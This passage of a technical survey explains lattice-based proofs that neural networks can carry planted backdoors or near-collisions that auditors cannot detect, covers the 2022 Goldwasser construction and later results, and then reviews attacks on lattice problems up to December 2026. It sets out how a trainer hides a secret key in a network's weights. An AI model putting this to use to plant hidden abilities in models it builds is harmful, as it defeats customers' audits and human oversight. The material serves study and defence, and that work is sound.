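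In a single-row example of the third step, the first layer is (0.83, 0.71, 0.62, 0.54, 0.40), and the later layers apply a leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 and multiply the result by 3. The inputs (1,1,0,0,0) and (0,0,1,1,1) give 1.54 and 1.56 after the first layer and 4.62 and 4.68 at the end. The later layers multiply distances by at least 0.03 and at most 3. From the final difference of 0.06 alone, the prover can conclude only that the first-layer outputs differ by at most 0.06/0.03 = 2, although they differ by 0.02. The strength formula includes the distortion to account for this loss.

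The attacker may use any method, including gradients, knowledge of the training data or a close study of individual neurons. The proof assumes nothing about the attacker's algorithm except that it is efficient and succeeds. It also covers an attacker who recovers $z$, since $x$ and $x+z$ form a near-collision.

Step 1 works because the trainer trains the later layers from the matrix and the data, without using $z$, so the prover can imitate her without knowing any secret. If she also used $z$ to set the later weights, those weights might reveal it, and the proof would not apply.

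The archive version for cryptographers, also by Bogdanov and colleagues, names LWE as the assumption, which is sufficient because of the reduction through CLWE.

### Why a planted secret does not invalidate the proof

The attacker's real target is a doctored network, but the prover gives him an honest one. The proof therefore has to rule out the possibility that he succeeds only on networks that contain a secret.

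A small total variation distance between the two kinds of network is not enough to prove security. If the distance is 3%, an attacker could in principle succeed on 1% of doctored networks and on no honest ones. That success rate is far from negligible, so the security claim would fail without contradicting the lattice assumption.

Bogdanov and colleagues therefore use a different measure of closeness. Let $N(A)$ be the number of sign vectors that keep every coordinate of $Ax$ within the limit the secret has to meet. A matrix with twice the average number of such vectors is twice as likely to come from the trainer's joint draw as from an honest draw. Let

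$$R = \frac{\mathbb E[N(A)^2]}{\mathbb E[N(A)]^2},$$

where the averages are over honest matrices. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an attacker who succeeds with probability $p$ on doctored networks succeeds with probability at least

$$p^2/R$$

on honest ones. (The logarithm of $R$ is the Rényi divergence between the two distributions.)

If $N(A)$ varies little from matrix to matrix, $R$ is close to 1. The attacker with a 1% success rate on doctored networks would then succeed on about one honest network in 10,000. In general, a success rate of $1/n^C$ becomes about $1/n^{2C}$, which is still not negligible, so the prover would again have an algorithm that contradicts the lattice assumption.

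### How well the weights conceal the secret

The variation in $N(A)$ also determines how well the secret is hidden. The total variation distance between doctored and honest first layers is half the average relative deviation of $N(A)$ from its mean. For example, if the number of suitable vectors deviates from its mean by 10% on average, the distance is 5%. Training the later layers cannot increase the distance, because the training procedure is the same for both kinds of matrix.

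In Ajtai's hash function, which works modulo $q$, the outputs for two different inputs are essentially independent, so the number of solutions varies little, whereas over the real numbers the outputs are correlated. If two sign vectors have inner product $rn$ and one of them meets the limit in some row, the other is up to $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as likely to meet it there as it would otherwise be. These factors multiply across the $m$ rows. For two random sign vectors, $r^2$ is $1/n$ on average, so a typical pair gives a total factor of about $1 + m/(2n)$. The effect on each pair is tiny, but nearly all pairs contribute, so $N(A)$ varies by a relative amount on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$.

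The rigorous bound of Bogdanov and colleagues is only slightly larger. The total variation distance is at most

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac mn\log\frac nm + e^{-\Omega(m)}}\right),$$

and the exponential term is insignificant unless $m$ is very small. The bound applies even to an auditor with unlimited computing power.

No proof could lower the bound by much, because a simple test achieves an advantage on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$. The test adds up the squares of all first-layer weights. In an honest matrix each square averages 1, so the total is about $mn$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2mn}$. In a doctored matrix each row has almost no component along $z$, which lowers the average total by about $m$. The auditor declares the network doctored if the total is below $mn - m/2$. When $n$ is 100 times $m$, the advantage is about 2.8%. If honest and doctored networks are equally likely, the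 auditor is then right about 51.4% of the time.

Several networks from the same trainer would give an auditor more evidence. If each has its own secret, the total deficit over $k$ networks grows in proportion to $k$, while the random spread grows only as $\sqrt k$. The test becomes reliable once $k$ is several times larger than $n/m$.

An advantage on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$ tends to zero, but not fast enough to be negligible in the cryptographic sense. By that standard, the concealment is weaker than what encryption schemes offer against efficient observers.

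### How the 2022 construction used lattice hardness

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a different ability, using the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, and it could sell this service to applicants.

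Formally, their backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a classifier and produces a key. The other uses the key to change any given input slightly so that the classification flips. They then define several properties:

- **White-box undetectability:** no efficient algorithm that sees the complete network can tell it from an honestly trained one with more than negligible advantage.
- **Black-box undetectability:** the same holds for algorithms that can only submit inputs and see the outputs.
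- **Non-replicability:** seeing inputs together with their altered versions does not help anyone create new altered inputs.

*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Vafa gave at MIT four years later, defines the ability in the opposite way. It requires that, for every input, the adversary can find a distant input with the same output.

The lattice-based construction of 2022 uses random Fourier features, which are networks with one hidden layer of cosine neurons. The hidden weights are random Gaussians, and training adjusts only the output layer. In the doctored version, the trainer draws the hidden weights from a sparse form of the layered distribution of homogeneous CLWE, and the secret direction is the key. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of nearly every hidden neuron's output, which flips the classification unless the input was extremely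 close to the decision boundary.

An efficient algorithm that recognised doctored networks would also distinguish layered data from Gaussian data, and so would give an efficient quantum algorithm for both GapSVP and SIVP. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of these problems has no such algorithm, so the doctored network is white-box undetectable.

In the 2022 proof, lattice hardness keeps other people from detecting that a secret exists. In the 2026 theorem, the secret is hidden without any assumption, and lattice hardness keeps other people from doing what the secret allows. A fast lattice algorithm could therefore expose the doctored 2022 networks. It could also let anyone find close near-collisions in the 2026 networks, but it would not reveal which trainers had planted one, because honestly trained networks contain near-collisions that are just as close.

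### A hidden key that gives no advantage

A well-hidden key is useful only if other people cannot achieve the same result without it, and the 2022 work did not analyse whether they can. Sam Gunn and Miranda Christ later pointed out that, for the lattice-based construction, an outsider can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than those produced with the key. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the construction's strength is therefore less than 1.

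Goldwasser and colleagues had expected the key to be far more powerful than ordinary adversarial examples. Using the key changes an input with $D$ coordinates by a distance of about $D^{\varepsilon}$ for a small constant $\varepsilon$, which they compared with about $\sqrt D$ for naturally occurring adversarial examples. But the $\sqrt D$ comes from theorems showing that most inputs have an adversarial example within that distance, and those theorems do not rule out much closer ones.

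Concealing the backdoor protects the key if honest networks have no adversarial examples that an efficient attacker can find. An attacker who found one in a doctored network could use that success as a test for the backdoor, which the lattice assumption rules out. The finding by Gunn and Christ implies that honest networks with random Fourier features are not this robust. The lattice assumption is unaffected, since the proof that the key is hidden remains correct.

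Another weakness of both lattice-based constructions is that the key holder adds the same vector to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two to recover the key and use it from then on.

Moving from one hidden layer to many was the main open problem after 2022. The MIT researcher Aleksander Mądry said in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that the "cascading behavior" of multilayer networks makes them hard to reason about. Training usually adjusts every weight and could erase a pattern planted at the start. In the same article, Or Zamir, one of the paper's authors, suggested that even the first layer of a deep network might offer clues. The 2026 theorem covers deep networks, but it avoids the difficulty Mądry described by keeping the first layer fixed and restricting the later ones.

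In both constructions, the trainer follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. A customer who checks that the company ran the right program on the right data would therefore not detect the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the customer can supply the random numbers herself, or generate them jointly with other parties so that no single party controls the result. For the 2026 theorem, choosing the first layer herself would be enough.

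### Results from other assumptions

Several related results do not use lattice problems. The most general, also from the 2022 paper, adds a signature check to an arbitrary classifier. If part of the input contains a valid signature on the rest, the check overrides the normal output. Nobody without the signing key can efficiently find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, and seeing some signed inputs does not help anyone sign new ones. But someone who reads the code may notice the check.

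The construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Their existence is a weaker assumption than the hardness of SIS or LWE, because if either problem is hard, one-way functions exist. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a four-layer network can check certain lattice-based signatures.

Two results assume that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard. The problem is to detect whether random data vary more along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Goldwasser and colleagues use this assumption for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, use it for already trained image classifiers. They assume that an efficient detector's advantage tends to zero, which is a weaker assumption than that it is negligible.

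The evidence for this assumption comes from the planted clique conjecture, the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can detect a moderately large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. The conjecture is itself about random instances, so sparse PCA lacks the worst-case foundation that LWE has.

| Result | Assumption | Models | What the assumption provides |
|---|---|---|---|
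| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | One-way functions | Any classifier | Concealment from people who only run the model, and protection against copying |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | Sparse PCA | One hidden layer with random weights | Concealment from efficient observers who see all weights |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Sparse PCA | Trained image classifiers | Concealment from efficient observers who see all weights |
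| Kalavasis and colleagues | Indistinguishability obfuscation | Networks and language models built around obfuscated circuits | Concealment from efficient observers who see all weights |

The last result covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in it must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them less natural than ordinary networks. They also object that obfuscation is still far from practical.

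In 2022 it was an open question whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues considered hiding the signature check with an obfuscator, but noted that the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation alone is too weak for this.

### Proving who trained a model

The secret $z$ of the 2026 theorem also has a benign use, since a trainer can reveal it to show that a network is hers. Anyone can then run the network on the zero vector and on $z$ and check that the two outputs are closer than a published threshold. The genuine secret always passes, while an efficient impostor has only a negligible chance of finding a vector that does. The check takes two queries, so it also works for a model that customers can use only over the internet. If the model does not accept negative numbers, the trainer can instead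 submit $x$ and $x + z$ for a suitable input $x$.

Anyone who sees one such demonstration learns the secret and can repeat the demonstration. Zero-knowledge proofs would solve this problem, because they let someone prove that she knows a value with a certain property without revealing anything else about it. The trainer could then prove her claim as often as she liked, and the earlier proofs would not help an impostor produce a new one. Such proofs often require a lot of computation for complicated statements, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect them to be practical here because the statement concerns only what the network does on two inputs.

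The check identifies whoever generated the first layer. If a competitor copies that layer and trains new layers after it that meet the same conditions, the original trainer's secret still works.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the proof still works after someone changes the weights. Suppose a thief adds independent random noise of size about $1/\sqrt n$ to every first-layer weight. For a typical input, this changes the first layer's output by only about one part in $\sqrt n$, but it moves every coordinate of $Az$ by about 1, which is more than enough to destroy the provable advantage. A user who distrusts the trainer could add the same noise to disable the hidden ability.

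## Attacks on lattice problems and how far the assumption can be trusted

The trainer keeps her advantage over outsiders only as long as nobody finds an efficient algorithm for the underlying lattice problems. Attacks using ordinary computers have improved slowly since the 1980s. It is less clear what quantum computers can do. Between 2024 and 2026, several researchers claimed polynomial-time quantum attacks that did not hold up. In November 2026, however, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for structured lattices that a panel of leading cryptographers took seriously.

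### LLL and block reduction

LLL, the 1982 algorithm that breaks CLWE without noise, extends the two-dimensional routine of subtracting and swapping to any dimension. It applies the routine to pairs of neighbouring basis vectors, ignoring the parts of both that lie along earlier vectors, and stops when no swap would make the first vector of a pair much shorter. It runs in polynomial time, and with the usual settings, the first vector of the new basis is at most $2^{(n-1)/2}$ times as long as the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice.

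At $n = 500$, LLL's guarantee allows its output to be $10^{75}$ times longer than the shortest vector, but in practice the output is far shorter. Let $V$ be the volume of the cell that the basis vectors span. A random lattice in 500 dimensions has a shortest vector of length about $5.4\,V^{1/n}$. In Gama and Nguyen's 2008 experiments, LLL's vectors had length about $1.022^n\,V^{1/n}$, which is roughly $50{,}000\,V^{1/n}$ at $n = 500$. LLL's vectors are therefore about ten thousand times longer than the shortest one, too long to break a well-chosen scheme. An article reposted by SoylentNews quotes the cryptographer Wessel van Woerden, who calls LLL-style algorithms a "basic building block" of the best known attacks.

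Those attacks use block reduction, which Schnorr introduced in 1987. The attacker chooses a block size $b$ and repeats three steps:

1. Take $b$ consecutive basis vectors and remove the parts that lie along earlier ones. This gives a lattice of dimension $b$.
2. Find a shortest vector of that smaller lattice with an exact algorithm.
3. Insert the corresponding vector into the full basis, tidy up with LLL and move on to the next block.

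Ignoring constants, the result is within a factor of about $b^{n/b}$ of the shortest vector, and the running time is exponential in $b$.

| Block size | Approximation factor | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (essentially LLL) | $2^{O(n)}$ | polynomial |
| $\sqrt n$ | $2^{\frac12\sqrt n\log n}$ | $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$ |
| $n/c$ for a constant $c$ | about $n^c$ | $2^{O(n/c)}$ |
| $n$ | 1 | $2^{O(n)}$ |

To reach any polynomial factor, the block size must be a fixed fraction of the dimension. Assuming hardness at a factor of $n^3$ instead of $n$ means accepting a smaller exponent in the attack's running time, but that time is still exponential.

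### Sieving

The exact search inside a block takes most of the running time. The fastest known method for this search is sieving, which Ajtai, Kumar and Sivakumar introduced in 2001. Sieving starts with a huge list of long lattice vectors and looks for pairs that point in similar directions. If two vectors of equal length are less than 60 degrees apart, their difference is shorter than either. The algorithm collects these differences into a new list and repeats the process on that list.

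In high dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular. Two random vectors are within 60 degrees of each other with probability about $(3/4)^{n/2} = 2^{-0.2075n}$, so the list needs roughly $2^{0.2075n}$ vectors before each one has another within 60 degrees. Comparing all pairs would take $2^{0.415n}$ steps. In 2016, Becker, Ducas, Gama and Laarhoven lowered this to $2^{0.292n}$ by sorting the vectors into overlapping regions of directions and comparing only those in the same region. Quantum search reduces the exponent to about $0.257n$.

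These figures rest on the heuristic that list vectors behave like random ones. The proven bound of $2^{0.7314n}$ is much higher, but an attack can work without a proven running time, and experiments support the heuristic. The standard attack on ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, requires a block size of around 400. At $n = 400$, the heuristic figures give about $2^{117}$ steps and a list of $10^{25}$ vectors.

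In 2021 Ducas, Stevens and van Woerden set a record in a public contest by finding a very short vector in a random 180-dimensional lattice. The computation took 52 days on one server with four graphics cards and 1.5 terabytes of memory. Later entrants have gone somewhat further. Going from 180 to 400 dimensions multiplies the time by about $2^{64}$ and the memory by about 50 trillion.

### SIS with a limit on each entry

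One version of SIS limits the largest entry of the solution instead of its length, and the security of ML-DSA signatures depends on a structured form of it. In 2025 Léo Ducas, Lynn Engelberts and Johanna Loyer proved that this version has an algorithm with running time

$$2^{O(n/\log\log n)}.$$

The time is only slightly subexponential. It eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every constant $c > 0$, but $\log\log n$ is only 4.3 when $n$ is a million.

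The algorithm goes back to David Wagner's 2002 work. It builds a long list of short vectors $x$ and groups those whose images $Ax$ nearly agree in the first few coordinates. Subtracting one vector in a group from another almost cancels those coordinates of the image. The algorithm then repeats this with the next few coordinates until it has covered them all. The 2025 proof adds random rounding at each stage, chosen to control the distribution of the vectors.

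The new algorithm finds solutions whose entries are at most $q$ divided by some fixed power of $\log n$. Linear algebra alone finds solutions with entries up to $q/2$, so the algorithm improves on a trivial method by only a polylogarithmic factor. A vector with 1,000 entries of size $q/10$ has length $3.2q$, which is longer than the useless solution $(q,0,\dots,0)$. Ajtai's theorem applies only to solutions considerably shorter than $q$, so the new algorithm does not lead to a faster algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. Ducas and his coauthors also saw no threat to ML-DSA at the sizes in use.

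### Quantum claims from 2024 to summer 2026

In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, which described a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain modulus-to-noise ratios. Through Regev's reduction, this would have solved GapSVP and SIVP on every lattice within a factor of about $n^{4.5}$. No quantum algorithm was then known to do this within any polynomial factor, even in subexponential time.

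Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, called the algorithm an extremely big deal if correct, though not quite a break of the main lattice cryptosystems. Regev's encryption, for instance, relies on hardness at a factor of about $n^{1.5}$, which the algorithm would not have reached. It would have done more damage to the theorems about near-collisions, at least against outsiders with quantum computers, because those theorems assume hardness at every polynomial factor.

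The claim lasted little more than a week before Chen announced a bug that he did not know how to fix. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found the bug independently, according to Cryptography Engineering's *A quick post on Chen's algorithm*. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, praised the speed of peer review and asked readers to imagine the situation if nobody had noticed the mistake.

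In 2025 Yifan Zhang proposed a replacement for the faulty step. Apon (2025) objected in *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing* that the first version could compute the answer only if the answer was already known, and that a later version was based on a misunderstanding of basic quantum mechanics.

In May 2026, Ming-Xing Luo of Southwest Jiaotong University claimed that a quantum computer with about 1,400 error-corrected qubits could break ML-KEM and several other lattice schemes at all their standard sizes. He started from the quantum attack on lattices with the special form that Soliloquy used. Critics reported flaws in the argument, and the claim did not gain acceptance.

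The next claim came from Daniel Simon, whose 1994 algorithm was a forerunner of Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring. On 31 July 2026 he posted a draft about the dihedral coset problem. In this problem, a quantum computer receives many states, each an equal superposition of

$$(0, x) \quad\text{and}\quad (1,\, x+s \bmod N).$$

The number $x$ is random and differs between states, while $s$ is always the same. The task is to find $s$. Measuring a state directly gives either $x$ or $x+s$, each of which is a random number on its own. Regev had shown in 2002 that a suitable efficient algorithm for this problem would also find short vectors in lattices that have one unusually short vector. Simon claimed a polynomial-time algorithm.

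About two weeks later, as Keyfactor recounts, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that Simon's approach cannot lead to an efficient solution. fprox changed the answer in the title of *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* to "No!". Gupte and her coauthors know of no way to repair the algorithm but do not claim that none exists. Simon responded with a note and a revised version in early October, but the three have not withdrawn their refutation. The episode also prompted contingency planning, with *Beyond LWE* (2026) examining which cryptographic assumptions would remain if somebody solved the dihedral coset problem.

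*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (November 2026) gives a related result that looks sound but does not extend to LWE. It treats a version in which $x$ and $s$ are vectors and the modulus has only small prime factors. LWE is equivalent to certain related problems, but the known conversion turns LWE samples into only a polynomial number of sufficiently clean quantum states, and the algorithm needs more. Attacking LWE this way would require either an algorithm that needs fewer states or a conversion that produces more.

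### HAWK

One attack from summer 2026 did work. It ran on ordinary computers and targeted a different lattice problem, that of finding the rotation that turns one lattice into another. HAWK, a candidate signature scheme in a NIST competition, relies on the difficulty of this problem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher and the language model Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry of HAWK's lattice, a way of mapping the lattice onto itself. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but nobody had found a usable one.

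The symmetry roughly halves the block size the attacker needs. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the estimated work fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ operations, a factor of 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the original security, but small keys were HAWK's main advantage. Its designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition.

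The attack on HAWK does not carry over to SIS, LWE or the other NIST signature candidates, but it weakens the argument that long scrutiny is a reason to trust lattice assumptions. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years, and the attack took 60 hours of work and about $100,000 in computing costs.

### The quasi-polynomial algorithm of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, with results from unreleased Claude models. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured problems, including variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic also released a version of the main claims in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

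Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the results to members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). IT之家's *松口气：21 位顶尖专家评估 Anthropic 量子加密研究* (2026) lists the group's 21 members, who include Micciancio, Peikert, Nguyen and Vaikuntanathan. These four built much of the theory behind lattice cryptography. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* describes the group's first assessment in detail.

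The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for a constant $c$. This grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than $2^{\sqrt n}$, let alone $2^{0.257n}$. Whether the improvement matters for a given scheme depends on what $n$ stands for. In a Module-LWE matrix, each block is $n \times n$, where $n$ is the ring degree, and the rank $k$ is the number of blocks along one side. The secret therefore has $nk$ coordinates.

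| Problem | Ring degree $n$ | Rank $k$ | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 256 | 2 | 512 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 256 | 3 | 768 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 256 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Ring-LWE of the same size | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Plain LWE of the same size | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

CIRG found that increasing the ring degree $n$ adds far less protection against quantum computers than experts had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep $n$ at 256 and increase the rank by adding blocks. As the rank grows, the matrix contains more independent random entries and becomes more like that of plain LWE.

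A quasi-polynomial running time can be enormous at $n = 256$. For example, a hypothetical algorithm that takes $2^{(\log n)^4}$ steps would need $2^{4096}$ steps, since $\log 256 = 8$, while sieving in 256 dimensions needs about $2^{75}$. The hypothetical algorithm would become faster than sieving only when $n$ reached several hundred thousand.

For the real algorithm, CIRG estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be nowhere near enough to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) gives the same quantity as a number with 302 digits. (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) presents it as a number of qubits, but CIRG's figure is for operations.)

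For ML-KEM-512, the new algorithm is slower than a brute-force quantum search for the secret key. The secret has 512 integer entries between −3 and 3, so there are $7^{512}$, or about $2^{1437}$, possible secrets. Quantum search needs only about the square root of that number of trials, around $2^{719}$.

CIRG nevertheless expects improvements soon. Their effect on the standards depends on whether they lower the cost at $n = 256$ or only at much larger $n$. Cloudflare's researchers concluded on 1 December that the method would need quantum hardware far beyond anything that exists, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

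The designers of ML-KEM had argued that the best known attacks make no use of the lattices' algebraic structure. In June 2026 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein objected on his cr.yp.to blog (2026) that this argument covers only part of what an attacker could exploit. He has long pointed to a polynomial-time quantum attack on an early encryption system of Gentry's when it uses the standard kind of ring. NP-hardness offers little reassurance either. *SVP∞ Is NP-Hard for Power-of-two Cyclotomic Ideals* (2026) proves that exact SVP, with length measured by the largest coordinate, is NP-hard even for a very symmetric family of lattices built from the type of ring in ML-KEM. This does not rule out a fast algorithm for approximate problems.

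The other three papers concern how ordinary and quantum computers can solve lattice problems. According to MeriTalk, they show how a solution to one problem helps with another and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic wrote that the three papers raise its confidence in unstructured lattices. CIRG agrees that they strengthen the theory. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes.

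### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time. The attacks build on a result about logic from October 2026.

The input to 3-SAT is a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables, each involving at most three of them, and the task is to decide whether some assignment meets every condition. Trying all assignments takes $2^n$ steps, and the best earlier algorithms take about $1.31^n$. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives the exact form, which is that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{cn}L^{O(1)}$, where $L$ is the length of the formula.

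On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had refuted the hypothesis. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) states the running time of Anthropic's algorithm as

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

For a million variables, ignoring the unknown constant, this is $2^{0.97n}$, much slower than $1.31^n = 2^{0.39n}$. According to the same paper, no algorithm of this type improves on older methods for general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables, which is far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

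Both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the computer-checked bound in OpenAI's proof is slightly weaker than the one in the article but still sufficient. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise an independent review. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports their written statement that nobody should take their participation as certification.

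In November, researchers were still describing the status of the hypothesis in different ways. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat it as false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) more cautiously refers to preprints that "claim to refute" it. The refutation is probably correct, because there are two separate proofs and both have been checked by computer, but the expert review still matters for confirming that the formal statements mean what the articles claim.

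Brunner and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis instead. It rules out 3-SAT algorithms that run in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for a constant $\varepsilon > 0$, and the new algorithms are not nearly that fast. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a million variables, the exponent would be about 250,000 instead of a million, and the gap between the two exponents would keep growing with $n$.

For lattices in general, the refutation removes an argument for hardness but does not supply an attack. In 2018, Aggarwal and Stephens-Davidowitz used strengthened forms of ETH to argue that approximating SVP within a certain constant factor takes exponential time. Their theorem remains true, but if ETH is false, so are those stronger assumptions. ETH never provided such an argument for hardness at the polynomial factors that matter for cryptography.

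A faster 3-SAT algorithm helps with a lattice problem only if the problem can be written as a small formula. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* explains that the natural encodings of certain problems on networks use on the order of $n\log n$ variables, and the extra factor of $\log n$ more than cancels the saving from a faster algorithm. Plain LWE looks even harder to encode compactly, because its matrix has $n^2$ independent entries and a direct encoding needs new variables for the intermediate results of about $n^2$ multiplications.

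Structured matrices allow much faster multiplication, in roughly $n\log n$ steps, which may explain why the reported attacks concern structured lattices. IT-Administrator gives neither the attacks' exact running time nor the parameters they reach, so it is hard to say how much they add to the quantum result. No comparable attack on unstructured lattices is known.

### Which guarantees are most exposed

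The machine-learning theorems about hidden abilities and hard learning problems rely either on plain LWE or directly on unstructured lattices, so the November algorithm does not affect them. They differ in how slow they require the best lattice algorithm to be.

| What must hold | Guarantees that depend on it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm, unstructured lattices | Near-collisions with many rows, periodic neurons, mixtures of about $\sqrt n$ Gaussians | No known attack |
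| No algorithm in time $2^{n^{\delta}}$ for a suitable $\delta < 1$, unstructured lattices | Mixtures with few components, halfspaces with arbitrary label noise, near-collisions with one row | No known attack, but little margin for one row |
| No algorithm in time $2^{\varepsilon n}$ for a suitable $\varepsilon > 0$, unstructured lattices | The improved factor of about $\sqrt n$ for SIS | No known attack, but a slight speed-up would be enough |
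| Hardness of structured lattices | ML-KEM, ML-DSA, encrypted inference with CKKS | Quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for some problems, no practical attack |

Polynomial hardness is the safest of these assumptions. All the results in the first row would still hold if someone found an algorithm that solved plain LWE in time $2^{n/\log\log n}$. They would formally hold even if the algorithm were quasi-polynomial, because $2^{(\log n)^c}$ eventually exceeds every polynomial when $c > 1$. In that case, however, they would have little practical value, since outsiders might be only moderately slower than the holder of the secret.

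New theorems still use this assumption. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) assumes that GapSVP and SIVP on general lattices are hard for quantum computers, and proves that certain ReLU networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn from noise-free examples, even with a quantum computer.

The results in the second row would also hold after a slight speed-up in lattice algorithms. An algorithm running in time $2^{n/\log\log n}$ would not contradict hardness against time $2^{n^{0.99}}$, because $n/\log\log n$ is eventually larger than $n^{0.99}$. A quasi-polynomial algorithm would refute the assumption behind all of these results.

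Known attacks come closer to breaking the assumption behind the single-row theorem than those behind the other theorems. For an approximation factor of $2^{d^{0.4}}$ on a $d$-dimensional lattice, block reduction needs a block size of about $d^{0.6}$ and so takes roughly $2^{d^{0.6}}$ time, while the theorem assumes that no algorithm can do it in $2^{d^{0.4}}$ time. For a factor of $2^{d^{0.49}}$, block reduction takes roughly $2^{d^{0.51}}$ time, and the assumed limit is $2^{d^{0.49}}$. The theorem needs the assumption for every exponent below 0.5, so a modest improvement in block reduction would refute the assumption.

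If there were a fast quantum algorithm for unstructured lattices, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's classical reduction would still be evidence that near-collisions are hard to find with ordinary computers. But results that depend on Regev's quantum reduction would lose its support, because that reduction would no longer be evidence that LWE is hard, even for ordinary computers.

### Disagreement over the November result

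Anthropic described its algorithm as "a limited signal" that further weaknesses in structured lattices could turn up, and said it had become less confident in these lattices over the long term. It still counts ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available. CIRG recommends that organisations continue to adopt them, because far smaller quantum computers could break the older systems they replace.

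Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of CIRG, told NPR that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. He still welcomed the work, because he thinks serious attempts to break cryptography are the only reason to trust it. Scott Aaronson was more worried, telling NPR that cryptography is in "a period of enormous volatility", given how quickly AI is producing new mathematics.

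Reactions in the cryptocurrency industry varied more, The Block reported. Mert Mumtaz, who runs the software company Helius, called the result a "nothingburger". Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation agreed that the algorithm's constants are enormous but warned that large constants have a history of shrinking. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, was concerned about systems that compute on encrypted data and called for alternatives to build them on. His concern applies directly to encrypted inference, where efficient schemes rely on large rings. *Cachemir*, for example, uses a ring degree of 65,536, which is 256 times that of ML-KEM, so a quasi-polynomial algorithm would become competitive against it sooner than against ML-KEM.

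Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening an assumption is not the same as breaking a system, and that a formally verified proof does not by itself establish the security consequences people attach to it. Both points hold for ML-KEM today. For a guarantee meant to last decades, Drake's warning matters more, because nobody has shown that the computation needed for an attack at ring degree 256 cannot fall.

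CIRG advises designers to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and to make each one easy to replace. A messaging service can replace a scheme with a software update, but a trainer cannot do the same once a network's weights are published, because people will keep their copies. A lattice algorithm discovered later would work on those copies too.

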